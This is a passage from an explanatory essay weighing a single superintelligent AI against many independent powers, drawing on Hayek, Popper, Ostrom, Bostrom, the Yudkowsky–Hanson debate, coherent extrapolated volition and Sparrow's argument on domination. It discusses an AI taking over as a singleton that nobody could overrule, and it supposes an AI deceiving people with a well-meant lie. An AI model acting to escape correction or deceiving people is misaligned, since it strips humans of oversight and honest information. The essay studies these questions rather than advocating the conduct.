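The 88% also depends on the attempts being independent. If all 20 methods rest on one theory of why girls leave school, they could all fail together. Say the theory has an even chance of being wrong, in which case every method fails, and that each method has a 20% chance if the theory is right. Each attempt still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 49%. Rossi described a real case in which many American programmes for prisoners were based on the idea that crime came from a disordered personality. That idea turned out to be of little use for reducing crime, however many versions of the therapy people tried.

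Copying can go wrong in two ways, and the first is that people copy a result that isn't real. In a Minneapolis experiment in the early 1980s, police officers answering domestic violence calls were randomly assigned either to arrest the suspect or to give advice and order the couple to separate. Arrest led to fewer repeat incidents over the next six months. Rossi listed this among the successes, and supporters of mandatory arrest used it to promote such laws across the United States. Stevenson recounts that researchers then ran six more trials elsewhere, and only one found a significant benefit. Together, the seven trials showed no large or consistent effect. The independent repeats revealed the mistake only after the laws had begun to spread.

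At other times people ignore a result that may be real. A chapter by the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, in the World Happiness Report (2025) found that the best charities in its sample increased happiness hundreds of times more per dollar than others. The institute's researchers half expected billionaires to get in touch, but its *One year on* (2026) describes a trickle of donations at first, followed by slower gains in influence. The researchers now think the best charities do about 1,000 times as much good as typical ones, a far bigger gap than 80,000 Hours would accept. People in their survey typically guessed that the best were three times better than average. Unlike a shop, which loses customers to its rivals if it ignores a better way of doing business, a charity can ignore a better programme and keep its donors for decades, because the people paying for the work are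 not the ones who receive it.

Copying worked in China. In 1978 farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land into family plots, and their harvest rose sharply. Provincial officials tolerated the experiment, and other places were trying similar things. Within a few years the government had extended family farming to almost the whole country. The idea came from people who were breaking the rules, but it took a powerful central government to spread it so fast.

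Parallel trials alone are no reason to prefer separate owners, because a single AI could run 20 trials of its own. Google and Microsoft each already run thousands under one management. A single owner could also make sure that every failure was recorded and avoid wasteful duplication, such as several laboratories unknowingly testing nearly the same drug. But separate owners allow somebody to try an idea that a central authority thinks is foolish. The Xiaogang farmers would never have got permission. A single AI could set aside resources for ideas it considered unlikely to work, but it would still choose them and judge the results.

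### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument against central direction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place rather than science, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. A central office receives it late, if at all, and as statistics that leave out the details that mattered. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make most decisions.

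Those people also need to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought they could learn most of it from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin, though hardly any of them know why, and no office has to find out who can most easily do without it.

The unrecorded smallpox outbreaks in India illustrate Hayek's point about knowledge, since the villagers knew who was ill and the government didn't. But search teams brought that knowledge out, and Hayek's solution, prices, would not have done so. Prices also reflect what people can pay, so a parent with no money has no effect on the price of a medicine, however badly the child needs it. Communities have found other ways to use local knowledge, including the rules for shared pastures and fisheries that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied.

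Hayek was writing in a long dispute over whether a socialist planner could calculate how best to use an economy's resources. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist on the other side, returned to it in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) and suggested that an electronic computer could now solve the planner's equations in under a second. The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked through the arithmetic in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The time needed to solve such a planning problem exactly grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. Shalizi generously allowed one second for a problem with about 12 million variables, one for each type of product in the Soviet economy. But a planner also has to know where and when each product is needed, and if this makes the problem a thousand times larger, the time grows by a factor of

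1,000^3.5 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰,

which turns one second into about a thousand years. This is a weak barrier to a superintelligence, since faster computers and approximate answers would both help, and markets don't find the exact solution either.

Recent economists have therefore argued more about knowledge than about computing. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could weaken Hayek's case by turning know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into something a firm can store and move, and by helping the centre use far more information. Both changes would favour bigger organisations with more decisions made at the top. For example, a mechanic's feel for a failing engine would matter less if sensors and a model could detect the same fault from a distant office.

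In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues against relying on AI for central planning. Data on how people behaved under old rules are a poor guide to how they will behave under new ones. People with useful information also need a reason to report it truthfully. A factory manager who expects the planner to demand more from efficient factories will hide some of what the factory can do, and faster computers won't change that. Some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. A family, for example, may not know what it would give up for a larger home until it has to decide.

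The single AI could get around part of this problem by watching what people do instead of asking them, but it would have to watch them very closely. Or it could put a copy of itself in every village and let each copy make the decisions there. This would deal with most of Hayek's objection, because the copies would have local knowledge and no reason to deceive one another, though the villagers might still have reasons to deceive the copies. But decisions would then be made locally, as Hayek argued they should be, and the single AI's remaining advantage would be that all the local decision-makers shared a goal.

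### Small steps that people can undo

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal" social engineering, which tackles one pressing evil at a time, over "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds society to fit a blueprint. People can agree that an epidemic is bad more easily than they can agree on the ideal society. If a health insurance scheme goes wrong, a government can repair it without much damage to anything else. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and rulers who have committed themselves fully to the blueprint have a strong motive to silence complaints.

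Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that officials work in small steps whether or not they admit it. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) describes how they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, adopt one, see what happens and adjust. Lindblom defended this as better than trying to rank every value and predict every consequence, which no official can do. An agency will overlook things, but in a society with many organised groups, most interests have someone who will watch over them and object.

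That last assumption is weak where it matters most for the world's poor. A child in Chad is 39 times as likely to die before age five as a child in Norway, but has no vote in the countries with the most money to spend. Parrou and Kraus note that African leaders promised in 2001 to spend 15% of their budgets on health, but the figure has stayed at around 6%. People who have not been born yet have no organised group. If its makers had succeeded in making it Friendly, a Friendly AI would take all of these people into account.

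Some changes also can't be made in small steps. In 1967 Sweden had to switch overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right, because letting a few cars go first would have been disastrous. The last 1% of smallpox cases mattered as much as the first 99%, since the disease could have spread again from any remaining case.

Stevenson's trials raise a more general difficulty for Popper. They tested the kind of limited reform that the piecemeal engineer favours, and most of the reforms had no lasting effect, because other forces in people's lives pushed them back to where they would have been anyway. Larger reforms might overcome those forces, but nobody can test a change to a whole system on a small scale first. Stevenson concludes that anyone who wants large social change has to accept considerable uncertainty. So would a superintelligence, unless it could predict how a society will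 respond much better than the record of human prediction suggests is possible.

Popper and Lindblom's case for small steps relied on outsiders who could say that a step had failed and make the government reverse it. A single AI could also work in small steps, for example by trying a reform in one town and measuring the result for five years before moving on. But if it judged its own experiments and nobody could overrule it, people would have no way to undo those steps.

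### A breast-screening trial in Sweden

AI can also make separate efforts work better without being in charge. One of the best tests so far is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each breast scan. Half the women had the usual double reading. For the other half, an AI program scored each scan for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

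Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, or about 67 more for every 1,000 women with cancer. The remaining cancers came to light between screenings. AI caused no more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

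The trial did not measure whether fewer women died. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be the dangerous ones, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Even so, this is a much better result than most social programmes have achieved. It came from one health service testing one tool, and other countries can judge the figures for themselves.

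The trial was also slow. The first women joined in April 2021 and the full results came out in January 2026, by which time AI had changed a great deal. A health service that buys a newer program has to judge how far the trial's results apply to it. The benefit goes first to countries that already have scanners and a screening programme, so most women in the poorest countries will have to wait for somebody to pay for those.

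## Problems caused by a lack of coordination

Some problems persist even when each separate effort is run well. A fishing fleet catches more fish if it has better boats and an AI that predicts where the shoals will be. If every fleet on the same sea makes these improvements, the fish run out sooner. One fleet could catch less, but the others would take most of what it left. Better tools can therefore make a coordination problem worse, so the case for a single authority is stronger here than in medicine.

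### Ten countries and a shared benefit

Suppose ten countries can each pay 1 unit towards preventing pandemics, and each payment gives every one of the ten, including the payer, a benefit worth 0.3 units. A country loses 0.7 units by paying, whatever the others do, so if each considers only its own interest, none pays. But if all ten paid, each would receive benefits worth 3 units, for a net gain of 2.

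| Countries that pay | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 20 |

This is the free-rider problem. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) credits a 1965 work by Mancur Olson with showing that it threatens any group that organises for a shared goal. Cleverer finance ministers would not help the ten countries, because refusing to pay is in each country's own financial interest.

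An authority that fined every non-payer more than 0.7 would make paying the best choice for each country. Together the countries would then gain the whole 20, less the cost of running the authority. The authority would have to see who had paid and be strong enough to collect the fines, but it would not have to be especially intelligent. It could also use that strength to make every country pay 1 for something that gave each of them only 0.05 per payment, which would leave each of the ten worse off by 0.5.

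The countries could achieve part of the possible gain without any authority. If four of them agree to pay as long as all four do, each gains 0.2. If one left, the other three would be paying at a loss and would stop, so nobody has a reason to leave. A group of five is less stable, because a country that left would gain 1.2 instead of 0.5 while the other four kept paying. The agreement among four gives all the countries together 8 of the possible 20.

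If the countries face the same choice every year, they can do better. A country that cheats gains 0.7 once, but it loses 2 in every later year if the others respond by ending the scheme. But the other nine would still gain 1.7 each by carrying on without it, so a country tempted to cheat may not believe they would end the scheme.

### Bostrom's four cases

Bostrom gave four examples of coordination problems that a good singleton would solve and that many independent powers might not.

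The first problem is arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several missile treaties and used satellites to check on each other, though some of the treaties have since lapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it. These cases suggest that arms agreements are more likely to work when each side can detect cheating.

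Bostrom's second case is a race to colonise space. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton the colonists would burn up the resources they were competing for. Nobody can test this prediction yet.

The third case is extreme inequality. One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom points out that the winner might become a singleton, so his remedy is to create a fairer singleton beforehand. A binding agreement to share the gains might work just as well, if the parties made it before anyone knew who would win.

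The fourth problem is harmful evolutionary pressure. Whatever copies itself fastest eventually predominates, whether or not its life is worth living. If 1% of a population has a trait that makes its carriers' numbers grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, about 59% will have the trait after 500 years. A singleton could change which traits give a reproductive advantage.

### A power above the competition

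The blogger Scott Alexander combined these worries in a 2014 essay, *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrificed their children. Alexander uses the name for any competition in which people must give up something they value or lose to others who do. For example, parents take second jobs to afford a house near a good school, and house prices rise until everyone has the same houses as before but less time at home.

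Alexander thinks four things have kept such competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need for firms to please customers and politicians to please voters. He expects technology to weaken most of these. For example, a coffee grower has to offer tolerable conditions only while it needs workers, and robots that can pick the beans would remove that need. Governments can stop some of this competition, but they also compete with one another. He concludes that only a superintelligence that shares human values and stands above all competition could end the problem for good.

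A human monarch would not be enough to solve coordination problems, because monarchs have to compete for the loyalty of generals and tax collectors. An AI that did its own work would not depend on generals or tax collectors.

The essay also gives an example of why competition is weaker among people than among minds that can be copied. Members of one religious movement hope to have about eight children per couple, and calculate that this would take them from 2% of the population to half of it within three generations. But Alexander notes that about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of the eight children would remain believers, too few to replace their two parents, and the movement would shrink. A program that copied its values exactly would have no such losses, so his argument is much stronger for a future full of artificial minds than for the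 world today.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander's pessimism depends on assuming that everyone is completely selfish, and that kindness would win if people were only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in the ten-country example. If each country valued a gain elsewhere at a twentieth of its own, a payment would be worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.44, to the country that made it. This is less than the payment costs, so nobody would pay. With a hundred countries that each received 0.3, the payment would be worth about 1.79 and every country would pay, because each payment would help more countries.

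In *Earth a Status Report*, Hanson answered Alexander by arguing that competition between the largest units has so far been the only robust cure for decaying institutions, and that a global government might decay too. On this view, the singleton would remove harmful competition, but also the competition that keeps rulers competent.

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a blog debate from late 2008 in which Hanson warned against what he called total tech wars. If people expect their rivals to treat a new technology as a fight to the finish, they may have to do the same, even if peaceful trade would have been better for everyone.

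Yudkowsky thought this fear could be self-fulfilling only under certain conditions, and he distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth, nobody gets far ahead. If it is steeper, a party that refuses to share may dominate, so much depends on whether people trust one another. If there are sudden jumps, whoever makes the next one can take over even after years of sharing. He put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third, while Hanson doubted that any AI would improve that fast.

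In "Singletons Rule OK", posted on 30 November 2008, Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that powers that could attack one another at any time would waste enormous resources on defence. Someone could also torture captive minds on a computer orbiting a distant star, and nobody could stop it. In his view, any world that has truly abolished slavery must have some way of preventing it everywhere.

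Hanson conceded that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind to have, but he feared the total war that creating one might require. Telling the world that you are building an AI to take it over sounded to him like a declaration of war, and it could provoke serious conflict even if the AI turned out to be incapable of taking over. Yudkowsky objected that writing a program attacks nobody and that he had no wish to defeat the rest of the world. This is a fair reply about his own motives, but a rival government would have no way to check them.

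The ten-country example shows how much the risk of war matters. Suppose that an attempt to set up the authority either succeeds, producing the gain of 20, or starts a war that leaves the countries worse off by 100 in total. If the alternative is no cooperation at all, the attempt is worth making if the chance of war is below one in six. If the alternative is the agreement among four countries, which already produces a gain of 8, the chance has to be below one in ten. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more that separate parties can achieve by agreement, the less risk is worth taking to create a singleton.

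### Other ways to coordinate

Even if the world did need a singleton, it would not have to be an AI. It could be a democratic world republic, and Bostrom also counts a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow such a code and can recognise cheats, joining is in everyone else's self-interest, so the code spreads without a ruler.

If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, Yudkowsky's fallback was to try to get uploaded human minds to set up a constitutional system under majority control. He said he wanted "certain stable global properties", and a singleton was one way to provide them.

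People have also solved many coordination problems with much less than a singleton. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of a shared resource, such as a pasture, will inevitably ruin it unless the state or private owners take it over. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) found in *Revisiting the Commons* that this is often false. They cite a study of the grasslands where Mongolia, Russia and China meet. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional system of shared pastures and seasonal movement, and about a tenth of its grassland in the area had deteriorated. Russia imposed state farms with permanent settlements, and about three-quarters of its grassland there had deteriorated. China tried state farms and then divided the pasture among households, and over a third of its grassland there had deteriorated. The three countries differ in other ways, so the system of ownership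 may not explain the whole gap.

A government project in Nepal replaced five irrigation systems that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees. The new system, Chiregad, was better engineered, but it never supplied water reliably to more than two of the villages the old systems had served, and harvests fell. Its designers had not studied the farmers' rules for sharing water and repair work. A superintelligence would presumably have asked about those rules, but any planner who treats the visible equipment as the whole system risks the same failure.

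Ostrom and colleagues list the conditions that help users to govern themselves:

- They depend heavily on the resource and care about its future.
- They know where its boundaries are and can tell what state it is in.
- They agree on how it works and how their actions affect it.
- They start with some trust in one another and can watch for cheating cheaply.
- They are free to make their own rules.

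Coordinating the use of a shared resource gets harder as the resource becomes larger and more complex, and as its users' interests diverge. National governments can help by providing information and enforcing what local people have agreed.

Most of these conditions are weaker worldwide. Nearly two hundred countries share the atmosphere, and no government above them can enforce an agreement. They disagree about who should cut emissions and by how much, and some would suffer far more than others from a warmer climate. Ostrom (2008), in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, accepted that effective arrangements had proved harder to establish globally than locally, but she also blamed part of the trouble on officials who promoted one ideal solution for every resource. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more hopeful, arguing that the logic of the problem is similar at both scales.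 That is a reason to try similar methods, but it does not give countries the trust that villagers build over decades of living side by side.

*The Challenge of Climate Change* notes that one country acting alone would achieve far too little, but also warns against waiting for negotiations to produce a single worldwide solution. The table of payments shows why both points can be true, since a country that pays alone loses 0.7, while a group of four already gains.

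### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that separate states can solve a global problem. The treaty phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that countries adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987 and that every country has since ratified it.

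Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that, if present policies continue, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the hole in any one year is weaker evidence, because WMO (2025) attributes part of the low ozone loss in 2024 to natural variation.

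The treaty changed each government's incentives. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, which worked like the fine in the ten-country example. A fund also helps poorer countries switch away from them. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes how responsibility is divided, with an executive committee managing the fund and UN agencies, the World Bank and individual countries carrying out the work.

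Ozone was also a relatively easy case. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and farms in every country, so cutting it costs more and affects more people. The Montreal Protocol shows that some global problems can be solved without a ruler, but it is only weak evidence that the same approach will work for climate change.

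The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although governments reported almost no production. Scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Outsiders could detect the cheating without anyone's permission because the gas drifted across borders.

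### How AI could help separate parties agree

AI could make other kinds of cheating as easy to see. If a country is certain to be fined for not paying its 1, any fine above 0.7 will deter it. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 7. No country would agree to such a fine, and perhaps none could collect it. Better detection can therefore replace a good deal of central power. Ostrom and colleagues similarly noted in 1999 that tracking devices and the internet were beginning to let members of large groups watch one another as villagers do.

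Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 factories, ten of which are breaking it. If an AI that reads satellite images flags 90% of the violators and mistakenly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 109 factories, only nine of them violators. That evidence alone wouldn't justify a penalty, but inspectors can visit 109 factories far more easily than 10,000. The system would be less useful against a weapon that someone could make in an ordinary basement. The treaty's members would also have to trust the AI, so rivals might each want to run their own and compare the results.

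AI could help with the bargaining too, as in the dispute over the valley. But it could also help cheaters hide, so verification might not improve if concealment improved equally fast.

Agreements between AIs might be easier to enforce than agreements between people. Yudkowsky mentioned treaties that the parties would enforce by examining one another's source code. Such an examination might prove that a program intends to keep a promise, which a person cannot prove. This would take better methods than exist today, because the behaviour of current AI systems depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a contract. The parties would also need proof that the program they examined was the one running.

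To stop the race towards superintelligence, as MIRI wants, people would have to solve a coordination problem without the single AI's help. Each company or government has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky contrasts ordinary violence with lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid by obeying known rules. Human governments would have to back a treaty against the race with lawful force.

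## Whose wishes the AI would serve, and whether people would be free under it

An authority strong enough to make ten countries pay for pandemic prevention could also make them pay for something they would be better off without, so its goals matter a great deal. Supporters of the single AI reply that it would be well designed, but its designers would still have to decide which goals to give it.

The AI's builders could give it a list of values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argued that any list would leave things out. People have hundreds of drives, and a machine that served only ten of them might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. The people writing the list might also be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's views, imagines ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to arrange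 glorious deaths in battle.

Yudkowsky's alternative was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would work out what people would agree that they wanted if they knew more and thought longer, and would act on that.

### How the proposal works

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's "decision". Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, so in that sense he wants box B. "Extrapolation" means working out that volition, which here requires adding one fact to Fred's mind.

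In other cases, the AI would have to do much more. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he were less hateful. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI would be discounting one of Fred's feelings by Fred's own standards. It would also have to imagine people growing up together, because people change one another's minds.

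Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would refuse a banana when offered one and complain if nobody offered.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At a long distance he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

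The AI would then look for wishes that many people share, which Yudkowsky called coherence. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it. He suggested that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. He gave no formula, but if each person in the 60% cared with a strength of 1 and each person in the 10% with a strength of 8, the totals would be 60 and 80.

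The AI would need wide agreement to make something specific happen, but less to prevent something. Suppose it is 80% sure that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Suppose there are 100 possible futures, one of them the best, and an AI whose judgement is no better than chance. If it forbids one future, it has a 1% chance of ruling out the best. If it steers the world into one future, it has a 99% chance of missing the best. A mistaken ban therefore usually does less harm to humanity as a whole than a mistaken command. It can still be terrible for a few people, as when a ban on a small religion's central rite takes away most of what its members live for while barely limiting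 what the rest of the world can do.

If people's wishes turned out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wanted the young AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. An AI that guessed would impose its own choice on everyone while appearing to carry out theirs, and people might not notice the mistake until it was too late to correct it.

Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point. The first version of the AI would have to work well enough to determine what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules requiring broad agreement. He decided they might make it too hard to replace a poor first design, so they probably belonged in the world the AI would create. The published paper contains both views.

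### What Yudkowsky said later

Arbital, most of which dates from about 2016, describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. Nobody is that confident at present. Arbital recommends that their first advanced AI carry out a limited task, and presents CEV as a goal they could all agree in advance to try next.

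In 2023 Yudkowsky added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try". The occasion was a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one method of combining people's wishes. In this method everyone bargains over the future, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random gets to rule. Suppose 99% of people would create a world worth +1 to everybody else, while 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100. Without a deal, the average result for the majority is

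0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw was not smart enough to carry out CEV, and he said that this might include himself.

Yudkowsky had acknowledged a related danger in 2004. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to take away the other 20%'s say. He called this a real possibility but refused to prevent it by writing a bill of rights into the first design, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests a different check, in which the extrapolated wishes of the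 people who contributed to the project would approve or reject the result for everyone. This might prevent a disaster, but it would give the contributors a veto that the rest of humanity did not have.

A commenter on the same page asked whose wishes should count. The AI could give equal weight to every living person or to everyone who has ever lived, or it could weight people by their current influence. Yudkowsky chose living people, partly because that group is simple to define and includes everyone who might object. The commenter replied that there is an argument for each alternative. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of investors, researchers and regulators, whose consent the project might need.

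### People who know the facts may still disagree

Fred and his helper both want Fred to have the diamond, so a fact settles the matter. Facts often can't settle disputes about religion, family and justice. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that reasonable people disagree partly about which facts matter. Two voters could accept the same forecast of how a tax will affect growth and inequality and still vote differently because one cares more about the worst-off.

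*Against Coercion* (2026) adds that even experts, such as moral philosophers and legal scholars, would not agree on any list of moral values. They have spent their careers on such questions, so their disagreement is some evidence that more thought does not produce agreement. That evidence is far from conclusive, because a career is short compared with the thinking Yudkowsky had in mind. Opinion has also converged on some questions, such as slavery, which hardly anyone now defends. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate that kind of moral growth.

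People who disagree about moral questions could perhaps still agree on how to settle them. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but both trust experiments. Each might let a superintelligence work out the mass from the evidence, though neither would let it assume the other's figure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that preferences about how to settle moral questions are themselves values, and people differ over those too. For example, a believer may consult scripture while a utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare. The paper adds that even if moral realists are right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, they disagree about which ones. Data about how people behave would not show the AI who is right, and nobody has a way to measure justice as physicists measure an electron.

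*Societal and technological progress* (2025), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues, assumes that deep disagreement will last. It compares society to a patchwork quilt of communities, each with its own norms. People live side by side because they have customs and institutions for managing conflict, not because they share fundamental values, and trouble comes mainly when those customs and institutions break down. On this view, AI developers should aim for coexistence rather than seek values that everyone would accept. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise expresses doubt that human flourishing has to lead to one coherent endpoint, and it plans for many actors with different goals.

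A supporter of the single AI can accept most of this. Bostrom thought a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents, and under CEV the AI would stay out of matters on which people's wishes do not cohere. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop a machine that is about to kill people, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should not choose pizza toppings, because people would disagree about them. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped for a few background rules that people could learn and understand, with no attempt to manage the details of their lives.

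Disagreement between people limits what a single AI should do, but the AI could still be useful. Almost everyone wants fewer children to die of malaria, for example. It is harder to decide what the AI should do about questions that some people see as matters of personal taste and others see as matters of life and death.

### Two more years of school

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, although state law required attendance until 16. The parents feared that high school would draw their children away from their faith and farm life. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court should have considered what the children themselves wanted.

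Suppose a Friendly AI following CEV had to decide the case and knew the effects of two more years of school. In this hypothetical, a child's later income would rise by a fifth, and the chance of leaving the church would rise from 15% to 30%. The parents and the state's officials both accept these figures. The officials consider the higher chance of leaving harmless, or even a sign that the children are freer. To the parents, it may mean losing a child for eternity. Both sides now disagree more firmly than they did before they knew the figures.

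The AI might go further and consider what the parents would want if they knew whether their religion was true. If it is false, the extrapolated parents are no longer Amish and may well choose school. But they are very different from the parents who came to court, who would reject that conclusion. Yudkowsky thought that among humans, a person who has heard an argument and still disagrees should get to decide. He allowed an AI to look past such disagreement because he expected it to extrapolate more reliably and worried less that it would meddle for its own satisfaction.

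Extrapolating the child's wishes gives two answers. A boy who leaves school at 14 may become a contented farmer, and if he stays, he may become a contented engineer. Either man would be glad of the upbringing he had. In Yudkowsky's terms, the child's volition has spread, so the AI should leave the options open. It can't, because the boy will either be in school next year or not, and if the AI does nothing, his parents will decide.

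Leibo and colleagues' approach would look for an arrangement that both sides can live with. The state might let children leave school at 14 if they can read and do arithmetic, and guarantee a free school place to anyone who later leaves the community. The two sides would not have to agree on what childhood is for. The weakness of this approach is that part of the burden of keeping the peace between adults falls on the children. People have kept the peace on far worse terms, as when the founders of the United States left slavery to the individual states.

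People therefore have to choose some minimum standard for coexistence. For the conduct of AI systems, *Position* (2026) proposes accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, on the grounds that people need these for almost any goal. Beyond that minimum, values could differ. An AI following CEV might deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of a well-meant lie, and the minimum standard would forbid this. Developers can also test an AI's accuracy today, whereas nobody can test extrapolated wishes. But the standard would not settle the Amish case, since both leaving school and staying on are compatible with honesty, and requiring lawfulness does not resolve a dispute about what the law should be.

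Separate governments can set different rules, and researchers can compare the results. Germany, for example, is much stricter than the United States about making children attend school. A single AI could allow the same variety and even help families to move. But it would have to decide how much variety to allow anywhere, and if it decided wrongly, no country would be outside its reach. A multipolar world avoids that risk, but some children may grow up under cruel local rules that no outsider has the power to change.

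### Freedom under a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests that people might not be free even if the AI drew all these lines well. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if the people affected cannot control it, so that nothing forces the powerful party to respect what those people see as their interests. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free in this sense, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

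This view differs from the common idea that people are free as long as nobody is actually stopping them. Under it, a law can interfere with people's choices without making them less free. For example, a tax interferes with the taxpayer's choices, but citizens have some control over it if they can challenge it in public and vote out the government.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument as a series of premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

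1. Freedom is something that people should want.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The fourth premise needs the most defence, since a friendly AI would seem to have no wish to interfere arbitrarily. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI might ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer, but even under a government that listens, citizens are free only if they can remove it when they remain unconvinced. Writers on superintelligence generally expect that humans could not overpower a superintelligent AI.

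The AI's designers might instead build it so that it would never want to act against people. Sparrow thinks this would not be enough if the AI could still harm people whenever it wanted to, and that it would have to be incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a machine with desires fixed in this way would be a genuinely intelligent agent. Making its goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

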